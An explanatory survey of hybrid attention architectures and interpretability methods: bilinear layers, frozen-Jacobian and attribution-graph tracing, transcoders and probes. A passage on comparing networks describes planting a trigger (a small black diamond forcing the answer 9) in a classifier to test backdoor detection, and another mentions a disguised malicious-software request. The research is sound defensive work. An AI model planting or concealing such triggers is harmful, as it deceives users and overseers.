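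In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a hybrid with 2.8 trillion parameters, so hybrids are no longer limited to small or experimental models. In K3.1 Pro, whose weights followed in November, Moonshot kept the 69 linear layers but switched the 24 softmax layers to sparse attention, in which each layer selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for every query and applies softmax only to those. A position left out for one token can still be selected for the next, whereas a linear memory cannot restore details that it has lost.

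### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax had used a hybrid with fixed gates in its earlier models, but returned to softmax attention in every layer for M2 in October 2025. Sun, who led the model's pretraining, explains the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*. The hybrid had looked as good as full attention on standard tests, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at complex reasoning that combines several facts. The team developed tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but did not know whether the result would hold for still larger models or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses.

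Sun also cites engineering problems. Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding errors because its memory adds up contributions from the whole text. Han and colleagues found this too, and had to store the memory at higher precision. Another problem is prefix caching, in which a service saves its work on a text's opening and reuses it for later requests. A KV cache has separate entries for every token, so the service can reuse any part of the opening, but a linear memory covers only the text up to the point where the service saved it. Sun considered these problems solvable. In 2026 Moonshot released software for caching Kimi K3's linear layers, as Kimi (2026) reports.

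In the same month as MiniMax's decision, *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reported that a hybrid model beat full attention in matched comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. This hybrid used the delta rule and had about three linear layers per softmax layer, while MiniMax's earlier hybrids used fixed gates and had six or seven linear layers per softmax layer. Either difference could have contributed to the opposite conclusions.

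MiniMax chose sparse attention for its next model, M3, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*. Like the revised softmax layers in K3.1 Pro, sparse attention reduces computation while keeping softmax.

### Savings in computation and data

Linear attention is useful mainly because it saves computation and memory on long texts. Sun argues that other methods are more promising for reaching the same quality with fewer training tokens. The comparison by Wang and colleagues supports this. They trained all their 1.3-billion-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens, and the best hybrid of each type scored between 0.547 and 0.565 on general language tests, compared with 0.548 for the softmax model. Some hybrids might learn slightly more from the same text, but their advantage is too small to establish this without repeated training runs.

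The Ring-linear fits relate loss to computation, not to the amount of data, so they don't show how mixing linear and softmax attention affects data needs. Moonshot estimates that K3 turns training computation into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2, but that figure combines changes to the architecture, training methods and data. Converting an existing model takes extra data, equal to 3% of the tokens its softmax predecessor had already used in the case of the smaller Ring-linear model.

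## Bilinear layers: a non-linearity that can be read from the weights

Linear attention multiplies queries, keys and values, and an MLP layer can also use multiplication in place of its activation function. The resulting bilinear layer is non-linear, but its weights alone are enough to calculate exactly how each pair of inputs affects each output. Ordinary activation functions do not allow this, so non-linear operations differ in how far people can analyse them.

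### Why activation functions are hard to analyse

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, writes the hidden units of a ReLU layer as

ReLU(Wx) = m(x) ⊙ (Wx)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and m(x) contains a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The layer would be linear if m(x) were constant, but m(x) depends on the input, and in general the only way to find it is to run the input through the layer.

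Listing all the on-off patterns is not practical either. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) counted them in a small transformer with two MLP layers of 256 active ReLU units each. Among 220,738 sample inputs, there were 67,313 different patterns in the first layer and 145,834 in the second.

Activation functions also let many inputs interact at once. For inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) is 1 if all three inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, so switching on only one or two inputs has no effect. A unit with 100 inputs can depend on all 100 in the same way. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) states that activation functions typically create interactions of every order, meaning between any number of inputs.

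### From two linear maps to a symmetric matrix

A bilinear layer has two weight matrices, W and V, and computes its hidden units as

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

A third matrix then combines the hidden units into outputs. The linear map Wx replaces the m(x) of the ReLU formula.

Take one hidden unit, with weights w from the first matrix and v from the second. Its value is

(w·x)(v·x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢvⱼ xᵢxⱼ

This contains only products of two inputs. Since x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are equal, one can split their total weight evenly between them, which gives the symmetric matrix ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ). An output is a weighted sum of hidden units, so adding up their matrices with the same weights gives a single symmetric matrix B for that output:

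output = xᵀBx

Swapping w and v, or doubling one and halving the other, changes the weights but not B. Two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when they have the same B for every output. If we treat any biases as weights on a constant input, B also covers linear and constant effects.

An eigenvector of B is a direction e that B only stretches, so that Be = λe. The number λ is its eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and if each has length 1,

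xᵀBx = Σₖ λₖ (eₖ·x)²

The output is therefore a sum of separate terms, each of which measures how well the input matches one direction.

For the product x₁x₂, B has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two places. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½. So

x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4

For the inputs 2 and 3, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. The output is positive when the two inputs have the same sign and negative when their signs are opposite.

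Because of the square, an input and its negative have the same effect, so the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. The sign of the eigenvalue determines whether a match raises or lowers the output. Terms with eigenvalues near zero contribute little for inputs of moderate size, and one can often leave them out.

### Eigenvectors of image classifiers

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) applied this analysis to classifiers with one bilinear layer between two linear ones. They computed B for each class and displayed B's eigenvectors as images.

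For MNIST digits, the strongest eigenvectors resembled a whole digit or one of its strokes. The two strongest positive eigenvectors for the digit 5 detected its top stroke in different positions, and the next two detected its lower part. The negative ones detected features of other digits, such as an upward curve at the top right. For pictures of clothing, the eigenvectors mostly detected edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

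In the earlier experiments of Pearce and colleagues, each digit had 300 eigenvectors, and keeping only the ten with the largest eigenvalues lowered accuracy by less than 1%. The leading eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. However, MNIST is an easy test, since even linear models do well on it.

They used a toy task with a known answer. The network had to label an image "true" if it resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its negative, with black and white reversed. B had one large positive eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector closely matched the target image. Other researchers had needed several methods and the original data to solve this puzzle for a conventional network. But the task suits a bilinear layer unusually well, because a squared term has the same value for an image and its negative.

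### Regularization and readable eigenvectors

The formula for xᵀBx is exact for any weights, but people cannot always recognize anything in the eigenvectors. Without regularization (discouraging a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data), many eigenvectors had large values at the edges of the image, where digits rarely have ink.

Adding random noise to the inputs of every layer during training removed these values and raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Weight decay made the images cleaner still, but returned accuracy to its original level. In the later paper, Pearce and colleagues measured the effects of noise and weight decay separately. Noise in the input images concentrated each eigenvector on fewer pixels, while weight decay reduced the number of important eigenvectors. Noise increased that number in their measurements, although they write in the main text that it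 reduced it. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made little difference.

The values at the edges also affected the network's answers. Pearce and colleagues built a mask from the eigenvectors of an unregularized network, confining it to pixels used in fewer than 1% of the images. Adding this mask to test images made the network misclassify many of them as a chosen digit, more often than randomly rearranged masks did. The researchers needed no training images or gradients to build it. Reading the weights therefore exposed a weakness that would not be visible in an accuracy score on ordinary digits.

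### Pairs of features in language models

In a language model, single entries of a vector rarely have a clear meaning. Pearce and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite each vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Once a bilinear layer's inputs and outputs are both written as features, we can read from B which pairs of input features produce each output feature.

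The main example comes from a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories. One output feature makes positive words such as "good" more likely after a negation such as "not". Its strongest interactions were between features for negation and features that predict negative words. Neither kind had much effect alone, so the layer roughly computed whether both were present. An approximation from two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.76 with the output feature's true value when that feature was active.

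Pearce and colleagues chose this example because it was clear, but they also checked many other features, in models with up to 335 million parameters. For most of them, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 when the feature was active. A correlation of 0.75 corresponds to only about 56% of the variance.

The result also depends on the autoencoder. Training one 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed. Since an autoencoder learns its features from data, these explanations depend on that data as well as on the weights.

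### The cost in performance and data

Bilinear layers are a type of gated linear unit (GLU), in which one linear map of the input multiplies another. Most GLUs apply an activation function to one of the two maps. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared GLUs in a transformer that learned to fill in missing text. Layers with three matrices had fewer hidden units, so that all models had the same number of parameters. In the table, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

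| Layer | Hidden units | Function applied | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU(Wx) | max(0, z) | 1.677 |
| GLU | sigmoid(Wx) ⊙ Vx | 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | Wx ⊙ Vx | None | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | ReLU(Wx) ⊙ Vx | max(0, z) | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | Swish(Wx) ⊙ Vx | z·sigmoid(z) | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | GELU(Wx) ⊙ Vx | z·Φ(z) | 1.633 |

The bilinear layer achieved about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU, so most of the gain in this test came from the multiplication. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) also found lower losses for GLU, ReGLU and GEGLU than for a standard transformer.

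Pearce and colleagues found that their small language model needed 6% fewer passes through the data with SwiGLU to reach the bilinear version's final loss. With equal training time, the losses were almost identical (1.336 and 1.337) because the bilinear layer was faster to compute. The bilinear layer's disadvantage is therefore mainly that it needs more data, which matters most when data are scarce.

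Abohwo and Mosen (2025) compared small networks in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*. On pictures of clothing, a bilinear network scored 84.6%, ReGLU 84.2% and SwiGLU 86.8%. On children's stories, the three networks' losses differed by less than 0.005. They also designed a new gate that scored 86.2% on the clothing. Its leading eigenvectors were similar to those of a bilinear layer but, unlike a bilinear layer's, they don't describe the output exactly. Because the networks were small, these results only suggest how the layers compare in practice.

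In a larger test, Riggs (2026), in *tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, measured how much training data four language models of about 500 million parameters needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Models with bilinear layers needed about as much data as models with SwiGLU. Also replacing softmax attention with a version that multiplies two sets of query-key products increased the data needed by about 4%.

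Riggs estimates that the fully modified model performs somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better than standard attention. In smaller models, the modified versions did much worse, possibly because the training settings had been tuned for standard models of that size. Even the larger models are tiny by current standards; Kimi K3 has over 5,000 times as many parameters.

### Several layers

Each bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial. One layer computes products of two inputs, two layers compute products of up to four, and L layers compute products of up to 2ᴸ, so twelve layers reach degree 4,096. With 256 inputs and no biases, each output has 32,896 separate coefficients after one layer and about 183 million after two.

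One can repeat the eigenvector analysis layer by layer, treating each eigenvector of the last layer as an output of the layer before it. But with 300 eigenvectors per matrix, two layers give 90,000 eigenvectors for each digit, and each further layer multiplies that number by 300.

In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) avoid writing out the full polynomial by simplifying the layers in sequence. They trained networks to read digits in photographs of house numbers, a task on which a linear model scored only 23%. Bilinear networks with one to four layers scored 83.8% to 86.5%, compared with 85.7% to 88.0% for ReLU networks. In the three-layer network, they could remove about 70% of the internal dimensions without losing accuracy. The first two bilinear layers mostly multiplied features by the constant input, which is a linear operation,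 so most of the non-linear computation took place in the last layer. They expect deeper networks to be harder to interpret.

The polynomial form also lets researchers compare whole networks without test data. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) trained a house-number classifier to answer 9 whenever an image contained a small black diamond. The trigger worked 96% of the time, and accuracy on normal test images was 81%. They then measured how clearly different methods separated copies of the network saved before and after this training. Comparing outputs on normal images gave a separation of 0.09, while comparing weights gave 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the digit 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but an inspector would already have to know about the diamond. The weight-based method requires an earlier copy of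 the network, and in their experiments it was better at detecting changes than at finding the components responsible.

A network with readable weights can still be unstable on unfamiliar inputs. For example, doubling the input to a stack of four bilinear layers without biases multiplies the output by 65,536. Normalization limits this growth, but it usually divides each vector by its own length, which is not a polynomial operation. Dooms and colleagues instead divided by the same average for all inputs, which they could fold into the weights after training. Softmax attention is not polynomial either, and Pearce and colleagues kept it in their language models.

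### Models that already exist

Leading language models do not use bilinear layers. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that gated layers with an activation function remain the default, and that no exact equivalent of B exists for them. It adds that a bilinear layer requires training from scratch, but Pearce and colleagues had already converted an existing model, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), with some success. TinyLlama uses SwiGLU with the function z·sigmoid(βz). At β = 0 this function is z/2, which makes the layer bilinear, so they gradually lowered β from 1 to 0 while training continued. After 400 million tokens, the loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a model given the same extra training with β unchanged, and the gap was still shrinking.

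Researchers can also approximate an ordinary layer instead of replacing it. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derived formulas for the polynomial that best fits an MLP or gated layer, and examined the eigenvectors of the polynomial's quadratic part. Their quadratic approximations explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs of trained networks. The unexplained variance could still matter for particular inputs, as with the linear replacements for GPT-2's MLP layers.

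## Freezing the non-linear parts of a language model to trace one answer

Researchers can analyse a language model that has no bilinear layers by choosing one prompt, recording the values that the non-linear parts take for that prompt, and holding those values fixed. The remaining computation is largely linear, so they can trace the answer back to the words of the prompt. The explanation applies only to that prompt.

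### Credit in sums and products

In a sum, each input has a well-defined contribution. If the output is 3x₁ + 2x₂, with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 5, then x₁ contributes 12 and x₂ contributes 10 to the total of 22. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 12 whatever x₂ is.

For the same inputs, x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 5, the product x₁x₂ is 20. Setting either input to zero lowers it by 20, so the two effects add up to 40, twice the output. Splitting the credit evenly, with 10 for each input, is a convention. Holding x₁ at 4 turns the product into the linear function 4x₂, which gives all the credit to x₂, while holding x₂ at 5 gives it all to x₁. Both versions reproduce the 20, so when a network multiplies two signals, a linear explanation depends on which one the researcher holds fixed.

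### Three linear explanations of one output

Many language models use the function Swish(x) = x·sigmoid(x) in their MLP layers. At x = 2, sigmoid(x) is 0.881 and the output is 1.76. There are at least three ways to explain this output with a linear or affine function.

The derivative gives the effect of a small change in the input. At x = 2 it is 1.09, and multiplying it by the input gives 2.18, while the function's actual output is 1.76. The tangent line therefore needs a constant of −0.42, which can't be attributed to any input.

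A second way is to fit a simple model to the function's behaviour near the input. LIME, a widely used method from 2016, alters the input many times, records the outputs and fits a linear model that gives more weight to smaller alterations. It needs no access to the network's internals, but the result depends on which alterations are used. For example, a line fitted to Swish at x = 1, 2 and 3 is 1.06x − 0.34, while one fitted at x = 0, 2 and 4 is 0.98x − 0.07.

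The frozen map holds the factor sigmoid(x) at 0.881 and lets the other x vary.

| Function | At x = 2 | At x = 2.1 | At x = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish | 1.76 | 1.87 | −0.24 |
| Tangent line, 1.09x − 0.42 | 1.76 | 1.87 | −2.60 |
| Fitted line, 1.06x − 0.34 | 1.78 | 1.89 | −2.47 |
| Frozen map, 0.881x | 1.76 | 1.85 | −1.76 |

The frozen map accounts for the whole output without a constant, but it underestimates the effect of a small change. None of the three is useful at −2. In a ReLU network without biases, the frozen map and the derivative agree, because the network is exactly linear within each of its pieces. With Swish they differ, so one has to choose between explaining the output and predicting how it will change.

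### The detached Jacobian

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, calculated the frozen map of entire language models. The method holds three things at the values they take on the prompt: the number by which each normalization step divides, the non-linear factor in each MLP layer, and the attention weights. The linear layers in many open models have no biases, so the final vector, from which the model predicts the next token, becomes a sum with one term for each token of the prompt:

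y = Σᵢ Jᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the vector of token i and Jᵢ is a matrix. In Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian because standard software for computing derivatives can produce them if it treats the frozen values as constants.

Golden tested models from six families (Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2), the largest with 70 billion parameters. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the matrices reproduced the output with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output.

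This accuracy is expected, because freezing a value at its current level doesn't change the output. It is also weak evidence that the detached Jacobian explains the output. For any non-zero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/(x·x) maps x to y exactly, and building it requires no knowledge of the model. The detached Jacobian is more informative because its entries come from the model's weights.

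A few directions account for most of each matrix. Golden measured this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. For example, singular values of 10, 2 and 1 give a stable rank of 105/100 = 1.05, so the matrix acts almost as if it had a single direction. When Llama 3.1 8B continued the prompt with "Golden", the strongest directions in its later layers corresponded to words such as "bridge", "exit" and "Marin". In early layers, the words made no sense.

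In a pilot experiment, Golden also applied a matrix computed for "The Golden Gate" inside Qwen 3 8B while the model was continuing "Here is a painting of the". The model then wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge. So the matrices carry some information that affects the output for other prompts, although each matrix is a valid explanation only for the input it was computed from. Golden notes that the matrices would be extremely different even for nearby inputs.

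The choice of what to freeze also matters here. The MLP layers in Llama compute Swish(Wx) ⊙ Vx, and Golden froze the first factor. Freezing Vx and the sigmoid inside Swish instead would give the same output with different matrices, so it would divide credit differently.

### Building an attribution graph

A matrix that maps the prompt to the answer does not show the steps in between, so researchers at Anthropic combined freezing with a search for recognizable ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, which produces an attribution graph for each prompt. The graph's nodes are features, such as "this number ends in 6", and its edges are the features' contributions to one another.

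The first step is to replace the MLP layers. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes transcoders, small networks that learn to imitate what a layer does to its input:

f = ReLU(W_E x + b)  and  ŷ = W_D f

The replacement layer has the same form as an ordinary MLP layer, but it has many more units and is trained with a penalty that keeps nearly all of them at zero on any given token. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for replacing the original layer. First, ordinary units often respond to several unrelated things, whereas people can more often tell what one of the new units, called a sparse feature, responds to. Second, the direct connection between two features has the same weight for every input, so an explanation found on one prompt may carry over to others.

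Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads from one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%.

Swapping in a transcoder changes the model's behaviour. In an 18-layer research model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of fairly hard prompts, which the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on its own prompts, so such figures depend heavily on the test.

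The second step is to freeze the attention weights and the normalization divisors at their values on the chosen prompt. The third is to add an error node at each layer and token, equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's output. The resulting model matches the original exactly, but only on this prompt, because the error terms are specific to the input (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026).

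Edges now add up. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A = a_s w_st

where a_s is the activity of s and w_st is the total weight of all linear paths from s to t, through residual connections and frozen attention heads. The sum of all edges into t is the input of t. If that input exceeds the threshold of t, the activity of t equals it, and otherwise t is zero.

The thresholds are the only non-linear part left, and they still affect predictions. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1.5 receives 3.0, 1.5 and −0.5 from three sources, so its activity is 4.0. Removing the first source leaves an input of 1.0, which is below the threshold, so the activity falls to zero. This is a drop of 4.0, although the source contributed only 3.0.

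A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the last step is to remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found paths that work in parallel. One path determines the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for the combination 6 + 9, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths work with approximate sizes and promote sums near 92, and together all the paths single out 95.

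The combination feature is needed for the same reason that no affine function can compute exclusive-or. Suppose a single feature tried to detect all pairs of numbers that add up to 5. Its input f is an affine function of the features for the two numbers, so

f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)

If both values on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right does too, so the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, which features such as "6 + 9" provide.

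A graph describes the substitute model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph's paths in the original model by setting groups of features to the negative of their usual values. Reversing the "ends in 6" features suppressed the last-digit path and left the approximate path mostly intact, and the model answered 98. When they reversed the "ends in 9" features, it answered 91. Reversing the features for approximate size weakened the approximate path but not the last-digit path.

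These tests support the separation into paths, but they are coarse. The researchers changed several features at once, kept attention fixed and usually chose the layers where the effect was largest. In a broader comparison, they found a rank correlation of 0.72 between how strongly one feature influences another in the graph and how much the second changed in the real model when they removed the first.

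They also made the same changes in the substitute and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs therefore predict the next few steps after a change better than its distant consequences.

### Why the model attended where it did

The most serious omission comes from freezing attention. A graph shows what information an attention head moved from one position to another, but not why the head attended to the source position. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model picked out that word.

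The same happens with a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but omits how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues found that this omission makes the graphs essentially useless for many prompts. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces an image generator, has the same omission because it also freezes attention and leaves the causes of attention to future work.

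Attention weights aren't a sufficient explanation by themselves, and they have to be explained too. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) cites Jain and Wallace's 2019 finding that attention weights correlated poorly with the importance of the words they were assigned to.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, do this by giving credit to pairs. An attention score is a product of a query and a key. If the vector at the query position is a sum of features with activities aᵢ and directions uᵢ, and the vector at the key position is a sum of features with activities bⱼ and directions vⱼ, then

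score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ(uᵢᵀMvⱼ)

where M combines the head's query and key matrices. There are also terms for biases and for whatever the features miss. No rule for splitting a product between its two factors is necessary, because each term belongs to a pair. The price is the number of terms. With 100 active features at each position, one score has 10,000 of them. Ge and colleagues had used the same expansion in GPT-2, where it showed a feature for "Web" seeking out a position whose previous word was "Web".

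For "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues found two steps. Early in the text, heads at "Sally" attend to a title before a first name and copy the information that this person is an aunt. Later, heads at the second "Aunt" attend to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, which leads them to "Sally". To test this, the researchers weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in their effect on the attention scores of between 3 and 10% of heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

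Fewer than half as many heads were enough when Kamath and colleagues froze the attention of all the others. They take this as a sign that other heads compensate when some stop attending. A test that freezes attention can therefore overestimate how much the model relies on a given head.

In the multiple-choice question, heads at the end of the prompt attended more to positions with a "correct answer" feature. Moving that feature from option B to option A or C changed the model's answer to that option.

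To track individual heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which do not imitate the MLP layers. As a result, contributions through those layers are no longer linear and may be valid only very close to the given input.

Explaining a score is also different from explaining an attention weight, because softmax weights depend on the differences between positions' scores. If a pair of features adds 3 to every position's score, its contribution looks large, but the weights do not change.

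Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) account for this competition in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their method, ACC++, starts from one attention weight and divides the outputs of earlier parts of the model into signals. Each signal is one part's output along one direction that the attention head can read. ACC++ removes the most influential signal, recalculates the softmax, and repeats until the weight falls below a threshold. It treats the removed signals as the causes of the weight, then traces the attention heads that produced them in the same way. The method needs no transcoders, but it treats each MLP layer as a single unit.

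A standard test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". On sentences of this kind, the earlier version of the method, which used a linear substitute for softmax, produced graphs with an average of 688 nodes and 7,086 edges for Gemma-2 2B. ACC++ reduced them to 87 nodes and 215 edges by accounting for the non-linearity of softmax.

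Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal in words. The descriptions fitted better than chance, which is a weak standard, for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models.

### The share carried by error nodes

Error nodes make the sums exact, but nobody can interpret them, and they have no inputs to trace. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, someone disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the origin of the refusal.

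Two scores measure how common this is. Completeness is the average share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight given to influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of all influence on the answer that, when traced back to its source, begins at the words of the prompt instead of at an error node. It is stricter because errors enter at every step. If 90% of the input is error-free at each of five successive steps, completeness is 0.9, but only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence traces back to the prompt.

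Real graphs have a similar gap. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B and scored them on 100 prompts. The best had a completeness of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617, so about 38% of the influence on the answer began at error nodes. It did better than the others because the number of active features could vary between layers. The middle layers are the hardest to imitate. When that number was the same in every layer, transcoders missed over 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19.

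*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and about 0.8 for a Llama model with one billion parameters. These models are smaller, and the prompts were different, so the higher scores do not show that the transcoders were better.

Both scores cover only active features, but a model may give an answer because something kept a feature inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress a "can't answer" feature. An inactive feature does not appear in the graph unless a researcher already suspects its role and adds it.

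### Whether the substitute works in the same way

Even a transcoder with no error could compute the right outputs in different steps from the model. Suppose a model first computes whether a and b are both present, and a later layer combines the result with c. A cross-layer transcoder could use a single early feature, ReLU(a + b + c − 2), which is 1 only when all three are 1, and write its value directly to the later layer. The output would be correct, but the graph would show the model's two steps as one.

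*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrated this in a small logical model whose true computation was known. The transcoder rewrote multi-step computations as sums of single steps. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, an earlier account of the same work, adds that common sparsity penalties can encourage this shortcut, and gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. Ameisen and colleagues had seen a possible case on a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark. Transcoders that each covered one layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features of the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is less accurate if the model really builds up the concept over several layers.

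Two functions can have the same output at a point but respond differently to a change in input, as Swish and its frozen map do. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the Jacobian, or matrix of derivatives, of an ordinary single-layer transcoder with that of the MLP layer it imitates. The cosine similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 would mean that both respond to small changes in the same proportions.

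Nearly all of that similarity came from "neuron features", which closely match a single unit of the original layer. These features alone reached a similarity of about 0.3, while all the others together reached about 0.05. Neuron features made up roughly half of the active features in the later layers of the 13 transcoders studied.

The other features were also less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders, each with a million features, that differed only in their random starting weights. About 22,000 features appeared in both, and almost half of those were neuron features. A feature that appears in only one training run may reflect the transcoder more than the language model.

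Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether transcoders are necessary by keeping only the most active units of the original MLP layers and adding a trained linear correction. This substitute matched the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reproduced the layers' outputs less accurately. Graphs built from units had lower replacement scores than graphs built from one family of transcoders, but still contained recognizable steps. Transcoders were far better at isolating specific concepts. For particular two-word phrases, they had a feature that responded to the phrase in 76% of cases, while single units almost never did.

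The main results cover single-layer transcoders in models with up to 27 billion parameters, tested with small changes rather than large interventions. In a preliminary check of two cross-layer transcoders, the features that wrote most to later layers seemed to match the original units least.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks the claims that researchers make about features, from the weakest, that a feature is present in a model's activations, to the strongest, that it explains the computation. Supporting the strongest claim requires changing the feature and measuring how the model's behavior changes. The separate paths for 36 + 59 passed such a test in the original model, but most edges in most graphs have not been tested this way.

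## Reading concepts from activations with linear and non-linear probes

To test whether a concept is present in a model's activations, researchers usually use a linear probe. They run a trained network on labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and record the activation vector h at one layer. They then fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that the score

w·h + b

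is above zero for positive reviews and below zero for negative ones, and test it on new reviews. The network itself does not change. A non-linear probe replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible model, such as a small neural network.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes work for many concepts, which has led to the linear representation hypothesis that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, by Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), traces part of the idea to vectors for single words. The step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", which suggests a direction for gender. However, how often such analogies hold depends on the test. One set of word vectors, GloVe, solved 75% of the analogies in one collection but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

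The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that all features networks use are directions, and the weak form is that some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong form, but almost nothing could refute the weak one, so Lee and colleagues argue that a testable claim has to name the model, layer, feature and data. By December 2025 the phrase had appeared in 612 papers, many of which assumed the hypothesis to justify a linear method.

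### The case for near-linearity

In *DL models are secretly linear* (2023), Beren Millidge argued that networks are almost completely linear inside. The claim is not that the whole network is linear from input to output, since such a network would just be a linear regression that takes more compute than it needs. Millidge's evidence included the success of linear probes and the findings that moving along a direction inside some image generators adds sunglasses or long hair to a face, that erasing a few directions can often remove a concept, and that averaging the weights of separately fine-tuned models can produce a model that works.

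These observations involve different kinds of linearity. Averaging weights works if a model responds smoothly to changes in its parameters, which it could do without storing any concept as a direction.

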